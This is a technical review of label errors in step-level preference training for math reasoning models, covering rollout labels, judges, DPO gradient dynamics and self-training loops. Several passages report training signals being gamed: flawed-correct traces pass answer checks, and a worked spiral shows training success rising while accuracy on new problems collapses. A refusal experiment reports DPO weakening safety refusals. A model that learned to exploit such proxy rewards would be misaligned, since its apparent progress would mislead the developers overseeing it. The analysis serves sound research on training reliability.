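Labels for preference pairs have to compare steps. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, tested how well rollouts can detect a change in a model's chance of success from one step to the next. They used three reasoning models and five sets of competition problems, with 16 rollouts before and after each step:

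| Model | Average change between adjacent steps | Changes that 16 rollouts could detect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 21.5 points | 24.0% | 19.2–28.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.0 points | 18.7% | 2.9–47.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5.1 points | 2.3% | 0.0–9.2% |

The interval for gpt-oss-20b is wide, so its true rate could be much lower or higher. But the point estimates imply that, for each of the three models, at least three-quarters of the changes go undetected. Xiong and colleagues calculate that detecting a five-point change with 80% power would take about 1,600 rollouts at each end, a hundred times as many as they used.

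Larger declines over several steps are easier to detect. In one Qwen3-14B solution, the estimated chance of success fell from 89.1% to 18.8%, yet no single step showed a statistically clear drop. Rollouts could show that the solution had gone wrong somewhere, but they could not identify the step responsible, and a step-level pair needs that information.

The researchers also sampled alternatives for the same next step, which is closer to how developers build pairs. Of 27 candidates after one prefix, half had success rates of about 94% or more and only two were at or below 50%. If most alternatives are this similar, rollouts will often be an unreliable way to pick the better of two. Suppose the true success rates of two candidates are 90% and 85%. With 16 rollouts each, the worse candidate gets more successes about 24% of the time, and the two tie about 20% of the time. A developer who discards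 ties would build roughly three reversed pairs for every seven correct ones.

Such a pair is reversed only in value. Both steps may be mathematically correct, and if so the harm is probably small. Pairs that include one of the few bad candidates are more reliable because the gap in success rates is larger. Requiring a minimum gap would therefore remove many of the doubtful pairs, but it would also discard most of the data.

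### Why an early check found 94% agreement

Havrilla and colleagues hand-labeled 257 steps from 64 model-written solutions to GSM8K problems, and their rollout labels matched 94% of the hand labels. The sample is small, but even allowing for sampling error, the true agreement rate is probably above 90%.

Several features of that test favour rollout labels. GSM8K problems are short, and these solutions had four steps on average. The completing models came from the Llama 2 family and had been trained on GSM8K, so they could usually find the answer given enough tries. They also predate reasoning models that check and revise their own work, so they may have repaired fewer wrong steps than those models would.

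The error rate also depends on whether it is counted per step or per solution. If step labels were 94% accurate and their errors were independent, about 22% of four-step solutions would contain at least one wrong label. That is still far below the rates above 50% that Ding and colleagues found, but closer to them than the 6% error rate per step.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, show how much the difficulty of the problems matters. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained PRMs on labels from three sources and compared their ProcessBench scores:

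| Source of the training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, 860,000 solutions | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| A language model as judge, the same solutions | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| People (PRM800K), 264,000 solutions | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

Rollout labels gave the best PRM on GSM8K but by far the worst on the olympiad-level sets. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on rollout labels approved only 41.3% of the fully correct solutions, against 97.1% for the one trained on the judge's labels. This suggests that rollout labels err by marking correct steps as wrong, though the evidence is indirect because a PRM can make mistakes that its training labels did not contain. It fits Ding and colleagues' finding that rollouts reject correct steps when the completing model can't solve the problem.

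Zhang and colleagues then kept only solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained, so at least one of the two sources must have been wrong on each of the rest.

### How accurate are people and language models?

Human labels usually serve as the standard, but they contain errors too. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* had two people label a fifth of the solutions, then dropped the work of annotators who often disagreed with others, along with problems that annotators had called ambiguous. This removed about 20% of the data, even though the problems were grade-school math from GSM8K. The 20% is not an error rate, because removing an annotator also removes that person's correct labels.

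None of these studies gives an error rate for PRM800K. Xie and colleagues treat its human labels as the truth, so a correct rollout label counts as an error wherever the human label is wrong. The rollout labels could be somewhat more accurate than 61% to 67%, though human errors would have to be very common to explain most of the disagreement.

Careful labelling of difficult mathematics is slow. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,860 steps written by leading models on recent olympiad-style problems. Each label went through three rounds of review. The work took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step, which would be impractical for a training set with millions of steps.

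They then tested language models as judges of the same steps. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct steps a judge approves and the share of wrong steps it catches. A judge that approves every step therefore scores 50%. GPT-5 scored 86.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.4%, the open model gpt-oss-120B 78.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 70.6%. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which Zhang and colleagues had used as their judge, scored 56.0%.

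Weak judges mostly err by accepting wrong steps. Pandit and colleagues found that they marked nearly every step as correct. From the two summary scores reported for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, we calculate that it approved about 97% of correct steps and caught only about 15% of wrong ones. A developer who used it to filter olympiad solutions would remove few correct steps but leave in most of the wrong ones.

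Finding the first error was harder than judging solutions as a whole. GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 89.7% for deciding whether a solution was entirely correct, but 70.6% for naming the first wrong step. Step-DPO depends on finding the first error, and its released scripts use GPT-4o. In ProcessBench results listed by Ding and colleagues, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o found the exact first error in 70.0% of faulty GSM8K solutions, 54.4% of faulty MATH solutions and 45.2% of faulty Omni-MATH solutions. The rates in Step-DPO may be higher, because its pipeline gives GPT-4o only solutions known to have a wrong answer, whereas a judge in ProcessBench must also consider that there may be no error. Even so, Step-DPO's data probably included many solutions in which the wrong step was labelled as the first error.

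Current judges are likely to be more accurate than these older ones, and researchers have also begun to ask them more precise questions. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) has GPT-5.6 rate a step's validity separately from its progress towards a solution. A valid step that only repeats earlier work can then get a low progress rating without being called wrong, a distinction that rollout labels can't make.

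### Errors that repeat

The position of a step also affects its label. A completing model that starts from an early step still has most of the problem to solve, so it may fail from that step and succeed from a later one in the same solution. Havrilla and colleagues corrected for this by marking every step before a step marked right as right too. This works if the later success was genuine, but if one continuation from Maya's step 3 goes back and repairs the total, the rule marks both step 3 and the false sum in step 2 as right.

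They also found that passed steps were concentrated near the start of solutions and failed steps near the end. Models trained on the unbalanced labels learned to rely on position, passing almost all of the first few steps and failing steps near the end. To prevent this, the researchers balanced the numbers of passed and failed steps at each position. In Pandit and colleagues' data, real errors tended to appear a few steps into a solution, so a scorer that relies on position would miss many of them.

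Step-label errors are therefore systematic. They depend on the problem's difficulty, the model that makes the label and the step's position in the solution, so a training loss based on random flips is a poor fit for them. Li and colleagues assume random flips in their theoretical analysis, but note that the real noise varies from step to step.

More data doesn't average out errors like these. Suppose the completing model recovers from false sums in easy word problems 60% of the time. With eight rollouts and the one-success rule, more than 99.9% of those false sums are labeled right. If the same model can finish hard problems from a right step only 5% of the time, about 66% of those right steps are labeled wrong. Ten times as many problems of each kind would produce ten times as many wrong labels, still favoring false sums in easy problems and rejecting right steps in hard ones.

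## What does a wrong pair do to the model's probabilities?

The Step-DPO loss raises the odds of whichever step the label marks as preferred, even when the pair is reversed. How far the odds move depends largely on the rest of the data, because other pairs can contradict or repeat the wrong label.

### How hard each pair pulls

The odds of one step against another are the ratio of their probabilities. Let $c$ be the prefix, and let $\Delta$ be the change in the log-odds of the preferred step $s_w$ against the dispreferred step $s_l$ since training began:

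$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w\mid c)}{\pi_\theta(s_l\mid c)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_w\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_l\mid c)}$$

The Step-DPO loss for one pair is then $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The slope of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the reference model never changes, so the chain rule gives this gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(s_w\mid c)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(s_l\mid c)\big]$$

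Training moves the model's weights in the opposite direction to the gradient. The bracket sets that direction, which pushes the preferred step's probability up and the dispreferred step's down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ lies between 0 and 1 and scales the pair's effect on the update. The gradient for whole responses has the same form, and Xu and colleagues start from that gradient when they give each step its own weight.

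Before training, $\Delta$ is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. This holds even if the model is already fifty times as likely to write "12 + 5 = 17" as "12 + 5 = 18", because the weight depends only on how the probabilities have changed from the reference model's. Suppose training on correct pairs from similar problems doubles the probability of the step with 17 and halves that of the step with 18. With $\beta$ at 0.4, a correctly labeled pair of these steps then has a weight of 0.36, and a reversed one has 0.64. A reversed pair therefore gets the most weight when the model has already learned the right ranking from other data.

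The gap in weight between reversed and correct pairs widens during training. Correct pairs lose weight as the model fits them, while a reversed pair that still contradicts the model's ranking can approach a weight of 1. Once correct pairs have a weight of 0.1 and a reversed pair has 0.9, the reversed pair counts as much as nine correct ones.

### When other labels contradict the wrong one

These pulls can balance if the same comparison comes up many times. Suppose one step is certainly better, the labeller reverses the pair at a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, and $\Delta$ now measures the shift towards the step that is truly better. The average loss is:

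$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

It is lowest where its slope is zero, which means that $(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)=\varepsilon\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The left side is the total pull of the correct labels and the right side is that of the reversed ones. Since $\sigma(z)/\sigma(-z)=\exp(z)$, the solution is:

$$\Delta^{*}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

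Dividing by $\beta$ makes the shifts large. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the general rule, in which the best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward. A small $\beta$ thus turns a modest difference in reward into a big change in odds. With $\beta$ at 0.4, the optimum is:

| Flip rate | Odds of the better step multiplied by | Probability of the better step, from an even start |
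|---|---|---|
| 10% | 243 | 99.6% |
| 20% | 32 | 97.0% |
| 30% | 8.3 | 89.3% |
| 40% | 2.8 | 73.4% |
| 50% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 70% | 0.12 | 10.7% |

Training favours the better step as long as most labels for a comparison are correct, and flipping 10% of them does little damage. If more than half are flipped, training favours the worse step.

The average flip rate can hide this. If a labeller reverses 10% of all pairs and the errors fall evenly, the optimum raises the odds of every better step 243-fold. If the errors instead all fall on one-seventh of the problems, where the labeller reverses 70% of the pairs, the average is still 10%, but the odds of the better step on those problems fall about eightfold. Step labellers' errors are uneven in this way because they vary with the difficulty of the problem and the position of the step.

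### When a pair has only one label

The optimum above applies only when the same comparison has contradictory labels. Many step pairs probably occur only once in a dataset, with a single label. For such a pair, the loss $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, so it has no minimum at any finite $\Delta$. The weight shrinks but never reaches zero. The weight of a reversed pair falls to 0.1 after a 243-fold shift towards the wrong step, and to 0.01 after a shift of about 97,500-fold.

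The model therefore keeps fitting the error over repeated epochs (full passes through the data). Lai and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter models for eight epochs and those above 30 billion for four. With about 10,000 pairs in batches of 128, eight epochs take roughly 625 updates, and each reversed pair moves the model in the wrong direction eight times. The actual shifts may be much smaller than 243-fold, because the learning rate was low and correct pairs from similar problems counteract the reversed ones through the shared weights.

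Training on a reversed pair also has to overcome the model's starting preference before it changes which step the model ranks first. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that the DPO loss can fall a long way without changing a ranking, and that how far it must fall depends on the reference model's odds. If those odds favour the step with 17 by 50 to 1, the loss on a reversed pair has to fall from 0.69 to 0.19 before the model ranks the step with 18 first. If the odds are only 2 to 1, the loss only has to fall to 0.56. Wrong labels should therefore change rankings most easily on steps where the reference model's odds are close to even. The paper studied whole responses and found that the pairs hardest to learn were much longer than the easy ones, so both correct and wrong labels may change rankings more easily when the steps are short.

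The model can get worse even if the ranking stays the same. An eightfold shift towards 18 reduces the odds against it from 50:1 to about 6:1. If the model samples from only these two steps, it now writes the false sum 14% of the time instead of 2%. A test that always takes the most likely step would miss this change.

Some preference losses have a finite stopping point. Identity preference optimization (IPO) minimizes the squared distance between $\beta\Delta$ and one half, so a single pair stops changing the model once it has shifted the odds by a factor of $\exp(1/(2\beta))$, or about 3.5 at a $\beta$ of 0.4. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small synthetic experiment in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO avoided it. The limit also applies to correct pairs, so it restricts what the model can learn from them.

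### Four wrong pairs in Maya's problem

In a simplified model, each possible next step has its own score. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. That sum is the same for both candidates, so it cancels in the bracket of the gradient. Training therefore raises the score of the preferred step, lowers that of the dispreferred step by the same amount, and leaves all other scores unchanged.

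Suppose that, after step 1, the model chooses among four next steps, and training shifts the odds within one pair eightfold. The result depends on the pair:

| Next step | Before | Correct pair: 17 over 18 | Reversed pair: 18 over 17 | Two right steps: "5 + 12" over "12 + 5" | Two wrong steps: 16 over 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 5 = 17 | 70% | 88.1% | 38.7% | 27.1% | 66.1% |
| 5 + 12 = 17 | 20% | 8.9% | 31.3% | 61.9% | 18.9% |
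| 12 + 5 = 18 | 5% | 0.8% | 22.1% | 5.5% | 1.7% |
| 12 + 5 = 16 | 5% | 2.2% | 7.8% | 5.5% | 13.4% |
| Both right steps together | 90% | 97.0% | 70.0% | 89.0% | 85.0% |

The reversed pair does the most damage. The false sum becomes more than four times as likely, but the correct step loses more probability than the false one gains. Some of the difference goes to the other correct wording, whose score did not change. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports theoretical findings that DPO lowers the probability of dispreferred responses faster than it raises that of preferred ones. A reversed label makes the correct step the dispreferred response, so its probability falls faster than the false step's rises.

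When both steps in a pair are right, training on the pair mainly changes the model's wording, although the ideal shift is zero because neither step is better. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) points out that, for whole answers, the Bradley–Terry model implies equal rewards when the true preference is close to even, yet DPO treats the recorded label as certain. If the labels for such a pair were random and the comparison came up often, their effects would cancel out. But if the labeller regularly rejects the same kind of valid step, such as an unusual method, the model could gradually stop using that method.

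When both steps in a pair are wrong, nothing in the pair raises the probability of a correct step. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that, in general, the quality of the preferred responses dominates the result, and that DPO has no explicit signal to promote good responses that are missing from its comparisons. The pair can still help if it lowers the probability of the more common mistake. If 18 had started at 9% and 16 at 1%, the same training would have reduced the total for wrong steps from 10% to about 6%. With equal starting probabilities, the total rises to 15%.

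The fourth kind of wrong pair, which has the false total of 18 left in its prefix, affects the choice of step 3, so it is not in the table. The loss doesn't cover the prefix, so the pair doesn't directly train the model to write 18. Its direct effect appears only when the model writes 18 on its own, which happens 5% of the time in this example.

What the model learns from such a pair depends on the preferred step. If that step is "20 − 18 = 3", the model could repeat the false subtraction in problems where 18 is the correct total, because it uses the same weights to complete "20 − 18 =" there. If the preferred step is instead "The total should be 17, so the change is 3", the pair breaks the rule that the prefix must be sound, but it probably helps by training the model to correct its own mistakes.

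### How one pair moves steps outside it

Real models don't have a separate score for each step. The same weights produce all of them, so an update for one step also changes the scores of others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write the effect of one small update on prompt $x_u$ as a product:

$$\log\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x_o)-\log\pi_t(y\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,A(x_o)\,K(x_o,x_u)\,G(x_u)$$

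The left side is the change in the log-probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x_o$, which may be the training prompt or a different one, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. $G$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example, which for DPO includes the weight derived above. $K$ measures how strongly the same parameters affect both outputs, so it serves as a measure of how similar the two are to the model. $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability.

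To test this, they trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs from chat datasets. They tracked 500 of the prompts, along with rephrased responses that never appeared in training. Over eight epochs of DPO, rephrasings of the dispreferred responses lost probability faster than rephrasings of the preferred ones. A label therefore affects other ways of writing the same thing. If steps behave similarly, a reversed pair would also lower the probability of "5 + 12 = 17", and less probability would move to the other correct wording than the table suggests.

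Ren and Sutherland also found that nearly all the responses they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones. Most of the probability moved to the text that was already most likely under the model. The average log-probability of the model's top choice at each token rose from −113 to −63, a larger rise than preferred responses had shown during ordinary fine-tuning. They call this shift the *squeezing effect*. When training lowers the probability of one softmax output, much of the lost probability moves to whichever other output was already the most likely. The effect is strongest when the dispreferred output was already improbable.

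Squeezing can reduce the harm from a wrong pair. If the model's top choice is the correct step, "12 + 5 = 17", pushing down one of two wrong steps mostly raises the probability of the correct step. On a hard problem where the top choice is wrong, squeezing makes that wrong step more likely, even if both labels in the pair are accurate.

Squeezing is probably weaker for step pairs than for the chat responses in those tests. The chat responses came from other sources, so the models often gave them low probability, whereas Step-DPO samples its steps from a model similar to the one it trains. Squeezing could get stronger over several epochs, as the dispreferred step becomes improbable. For models that process images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) locates the effect in "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the preferred ones. Their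 DPO weight is small, but often not small enough to suppress their gradient. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to the same downward push, which acts fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends on the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one, so the loss can fall while both responses become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the preferred response's probability *likelihood displacement* and examine where the lost probability goes.

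Training on a preference pair can raise the probability of the opposite of the preferred answer. A language model scores each token by the inner product of the token's vector and a vector for the model's current internal state. DPO moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's vector, so whatever the two share cancels out. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1, −1) for "Never" and (0, 1) for "Yes", with starting probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%. If the label marks "No" as preferred to "Never", the difference is (0, 1), which is the vector for "Yes". Moving the state one unit in that direction changes the probabilities to about 41%, 3% and 56%. The loss falls because "No" is now about 16 times as likely as "Never", up from 6 times, but "Yes" has become the most likely answer.

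Razin and colleagues saw this in real models trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, averaged over ten runs, and variants of "Yes" became more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" reduced the probability of "Sure" from 98% to 39% and made "Maybe", "No" and "Never" more likely. When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability shifted mostly to harmless variants of the preferred word, such as lowercase "yes".

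For longer responses, they derived a similarity score from the model's internal states. Let $H^{+}$ be the sum of those states over the tokens of the preferred response and $H^{-}$ the sum for the dispreferred one. The score is:

$$\langle H^{+},H^{-}\rangle-\lVert H^{+}\rVert^{2}$$

Groups of chat pairs with higher scores showed larger drops in the probability of the preferred response. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict the drops. So we can't conclude that "12 + 5 = 17" and "12 + 5 = 18" will cause displacement just because they differ by one digit.

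Their refusal experiment is the closest to training on a pair of two right or two wrong steps. They trained models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own responses. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the preferred one. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates also fell when they trained only on pairs of two refusals or only on pairs of two non-refusals. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop.

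Choosing randomly between responses of the same type gave similar results, so the drop came from pairing two acceptable or two unacceptable responses, not from which refusal the reward model had picked. In the simplified table, a pair of two right steps caused a drop of only one percentage point, but these results suggest that the drop could be much larger in a real model. This is an inference, because the experiments used one-word answers and whole chat responses rather than steps. The two steps in a pair also share a long prefix and often differ in just a few tokens, which could strengthen or weaken the effect.

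Inconsistent labels add to the problem. In Razin and colleagues' analysis, a preferred response loses more probability if it also appears as the dispreferred response to other prompts. Common steps such as "4 × 3 = 12" could easily appear as both preferred and dispreferred responses if a labeller sometimes marks them as wrong.

### Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) varied the share of wrong labels directly, though again for whole responses. They trained T5-Large, a small, older model with 770 million parameters, to write summaries and dialogue. They treated a larger reward model's preferences as the true ones and corrupted between 5% and 50% of them. The same reward model then judged how often the trained model's output beat the starting model's.

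Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly with 45% of the labels wrong, but did harm at 50%. The optimum derived above gives a similar curve. If the two steps start out equally likely, raising the share of flipped labels from 10% to 20% lowers the probability of the better step by less than 3 points, while raising it from 40% to 50% lowers that probability by 23. This agreement is only rough support for the formula, because a win rate isn't the probability of a step.

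Gao and colleagues also tried a larger $\beta$, which keeps the model closer to the reference. It did not reduce the harm from noise, and in some settings it made the results worse. Judging by the formula, this is because $\beta$ scales the whole shift, so a larger value weakens the effect of correct and wrong labels alike. Losses that account for the flip rate, such as the one in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), are instead designed to cancel the wrong labels' average effect.

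One study compared three sources of label error. One flipped labels at random, another made more mistakes when the responses were close in quality, and the third added random error to the reward scores. At equal rates of wrong labels, the results did not differ significantly. The comparison doesn't settle whether the type of error matters for step labels, because none of the three sources consistently favoured the same kind of bad response.

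In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) studied how the effect of flipped labels depends on the data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs, using DPO and two related losses, to agree or disagree with statements about its own behaviour. They flipped up to half of the labels and measured how well the model ranked answers to new statements. One set of statements was about willingness to make acausal trades (deals between agents that cannot communicate), and the other was about a desire to remove safety precautions. The model's internal states separated the two sides much more clearly for the first set, and accuracy on that set held up at higher noise rates.

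Their theory gives the same pattern. If the two sides are well separated and there is enough data, the error stays close to zero until the flip rate $\varepsilon$ nears one half. Otherwise, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Raising the flip rate from 10% to 30% multiplies that term by 4, and raising it from 10% to 45% multiplies it by 64.

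For steps, separation would mean that the model's internal state before the step already contains enough information to identify the right continuation. That may be true for 12 + 5, but it is less likely for a subtle step in an olympiad proof. Labellers also make many of their mistakes on subtle steps, so wrong labels may be most common where the model is least robust to them.

The theory covers training only until the loss has fallen a limited amount, and eight epochs on one set of pairs could go beyond that. The guarantee also assumes that labels flip independently. Im and Li expect the error to be higher if the wrong labels fall in a worst-case pattern. A rollout labeller that repeatedly approves the same kind of false step is closer to that case than random flips are.

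## Do errors fade or grow when a model learns from its own attempts?

The wrong labels considered so far are in a fixed dataset. If the model instead generates its own training data and labels it using its own rollouts, each round of training changes the next round's labels. A bad step becomes less common if new rollouts from it end in wrong answers, but more common if the model has learned to reach the right answer despite it.

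*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) reports that wrong steps faded in some experiments and spread in others. The 7-billion-parameter models it used are now old, but later studies have built on its method and theory.

### More right answers, but not a better model

Researchers had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, with solutions, and fine-tuned a model on them. The fine-tuned model then attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept up to four varied solutions per problem that reached the right answer. DeepSeek-Math-7B learned as much from these self-written solutions as from twice as many problems with the stronger models' solutions.

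Adding more self-written solutions without adding new problems stopped helping. With the number of problems fixed at 8,000 or 16,000, accuracy levelled off as the number of solutions rose from 10,000 to 50,000, and on GSM8K it eventually got worse.

Setlur and colleagues blame flawed-correct traces, which reach the right answer despite a bad step. In one of their examples, Betty has half the money for a 100-dollar wallet and receives 15 and 30 dollars more. The model writes that she needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars, never uses the 200, and ends with the right answer, 5. Imitating this trace trains the model to write the useless line and then a good one, so it can learn to treat the useless line as a cause of the good one.

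To test this, they collected steps after which the starting policy usually failed and inserted them at random points in solutions with right answers, so every trace would still pass an answer check. The model trained on these traces did worse than the starting policy, and the researchers often found more such steps in its output. This is unusually direct evidence that wrong steps pass into a model, because the steps changed while the answers stayed right. But a randomly inserted step also interrupts the solution, and some of the damage may come from that interruption.

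### The value and advantage of a step

Setlur and colleagues then used rollouts to find the bad steps. Let $Q(c_i,s_i)$ be the value of step $s_i$ after its prefix $c_i$, which is the chance of success that a rollout label estimates. The *advantage* of a step is the change in value that it brings:

$$A(c_i,s_i)=Q(c_i,s_i)-Q(c_{i-1},s_{i-1})$$

Suppose a model solves Maya's problem 88% of the time after step 1, 90% of the time after "12 + 5 = 17" and 10% of the time after "12 + 5 = 18". Both sums follow step 1, so we subtract its value, 0.88, from each to get their advantages, 0.02 and −0.78. The gap between them is still 0.80 because we subtracted the same value from both.

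Their training method, *per-step DPO*, follows earlier work by Hwang and colleagues:

1. The starting policy writes eight solutions with wrong answers for each problem.
2. From each step, the policy tries to finish five times. The step scores 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise.
3. The first step with the lowest score ends the dispreferred response, which consists of that step and everything before it.
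4. A complete correct solution to the same problem is the preferred response.

The second stage applies the one-success rule with five tries, so like that rule it can label wrong steps correct and correct steps wrong. Unlike Step-DPO, the method doesn't require the two responses to share a prefix, so the loss also covers the correct steps before the wrong one.

### Why step pairs act like weighted imitation

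Setlur and colleagues prove their main theorem for cleaner pairs than these. Both candidates follow the same prefix, and the label prefers one of them with the Bradley–Terry probability for their advantages. The best policy for the DPO loss multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward, so with the advantage as the reward it is:

$$\pi^{*}(s\mid c)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid c)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(c,s)}{\beta}\right)$$

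*Advantage-weighted reinforcement learning* leads to the same policy. It imitates the model's own samples but gives each step a weight:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{A(c_i,s_i)}{\beta}\right)\log\pi(s_i\mid c_i)\right]$$

The reference model writes step $s$ after prefix $c$ with probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid c)$, and each copy has weight $\exp(A/\beta)$. The weighted sum of log-probabilities is highest when the policy gives each step a probability proportional to its total weight, which yields the formula above. Plain imitation gives every step in an accepted trace the same weight, including the step with Betty's 200 dollars.

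The same exponential applies to errors in the estimated advantage. Setlur and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 for MATH, and at that value, overestimating a step's advantage by 0.2 multiplies the step's odds by about 7.

In *GPO*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove a similar theorem in the same way. Both proofs take the advantages as given, so they don't cover bad estimates. GPO picks the step with the highest estimated advantage, restarts the model there and trains on the new continuations. By default it estimates each step's value from four rollouts, so the estimate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and the largest apparent jump will often be due to luck.

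Adding GPO to DPO still raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 82.4% to 86.8% on 500 MATH problems. When Yu and colleagues varied the number of rollouts from 2 to 16, accuracy generally rose with more rollouts and levelled off beyond 12. This is one of the few experiments to vary the precision of step estimates and then measure the trained policy, though the estimates decided only where to restart, not which continuation to prefer.

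### Eight times the data, and a smaller gain than it sounds

Per-step DPO did as well as ordinary fine-tuning that used eight times as many synthetic problems. Standard DPO, which paired whole right and wrong solutions at random, did not improve on the starting policy. Both methods trained on the model's failures, so the choice of what to reject evidently mattered a great deal.

The eightfold figure counts problems and leaves out the computation used for the rollouts. It also looks large because adding problems lowered the error rate so little. Setlur and colleagues found that the error rate fell roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems. At those rates, using eight times as many problems lowers the error rate by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

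Per-step DPO also improved the model that had learned from inserted bad steps, raising its accuracy by more than 6 percentage points. That model often failed after writing a bad step, so its rollouts could reveal which steps were bad.

The basic method searches only solutions with wrong answers, so it would never examine Betty's. A fuller version also runs rollouts on solutions with right answers, and ends another dispreferred response at the first step with a relatively low value. On MATH, this lowered the test error at every dataset size. The extra pairs also gave the model more data, so better labels may not explain the whole gain.

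### How a bad step comes to look good

The repair depends on the model failing after the bad step. According to Setlur and colleagues, if the model usually recovers on the training problems, the rollouts overestimate the step's value and training makes the step more common. The model then gets more practice at reaching the right answer from that step, so the next estimate is even higher.

Suppose a model has half memorized the answer to Maya's problem. After the correct total of 17, it subtracts and gets the right answer 60% of the time. After the false total of 18, it tends to skip the subtraction and write the memorized 3, so it gets the right answer 70% of the time. On new problems, where it has no memorized answer, a false total leads to the right answer only 10% of the time.

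The model starts by writing the false total in 10% of its solutions. Each round applies the formula for the best policy, with $\beta$ at 0.1 and the current model as the reference. Assume that each round also removes a quarter of the remaining failures after the false total, that success after a correct total stays at 60%, and that the habit carries over to new problems:

| | False total written | Success after it in training | Overall success in training | Overall success on new problems |
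|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 70% | 61% | 55% |
| Round 1 | 23% | 78% | 64% | 48% |
| Round 2 | 63% | 83% | 75% | 28% |
| Round 3 | 95% | 87% | 86% | 13% |

A developer who watched only the training problems would see steady progress. The false total's share grows if it scores higher than the correct total and shrinks if it scores lower, at a pace that depends on the assumptions. If the model had recovered from the false total only 50% of the time, the first update would have cut its share from 10% to about 4%.

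Scoring the best of five attempts would slow this loop. The false total would then succeed 99.8% of the time and the correct one 99.0%, so the first update would raise the false total's share only to about 11%. But this scoring would not penalize the false total either. Setlur and colleagues chose five attempts partly because the estimates vary less, and they warn in an appendix that using many attempts can overrate a step because of one lucky success. Their lower bound on the improvement from training shrinks as this overestimation grows.

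### A start that has already memorized the answers

Setlur and colleagues argued that the spiral happens but didn't measure it over successive rounds. Their closest experiment used a puzzle in which two paths lead out from the centre of a graph, and the model must write the path to a given end point. Only the first move is hard, because it requires tracing the path backwards from the end. The model can copy the remaining moves from the input. It can also fit the training graphs by memorizing their first moves, but this doesn't help on new graphs.

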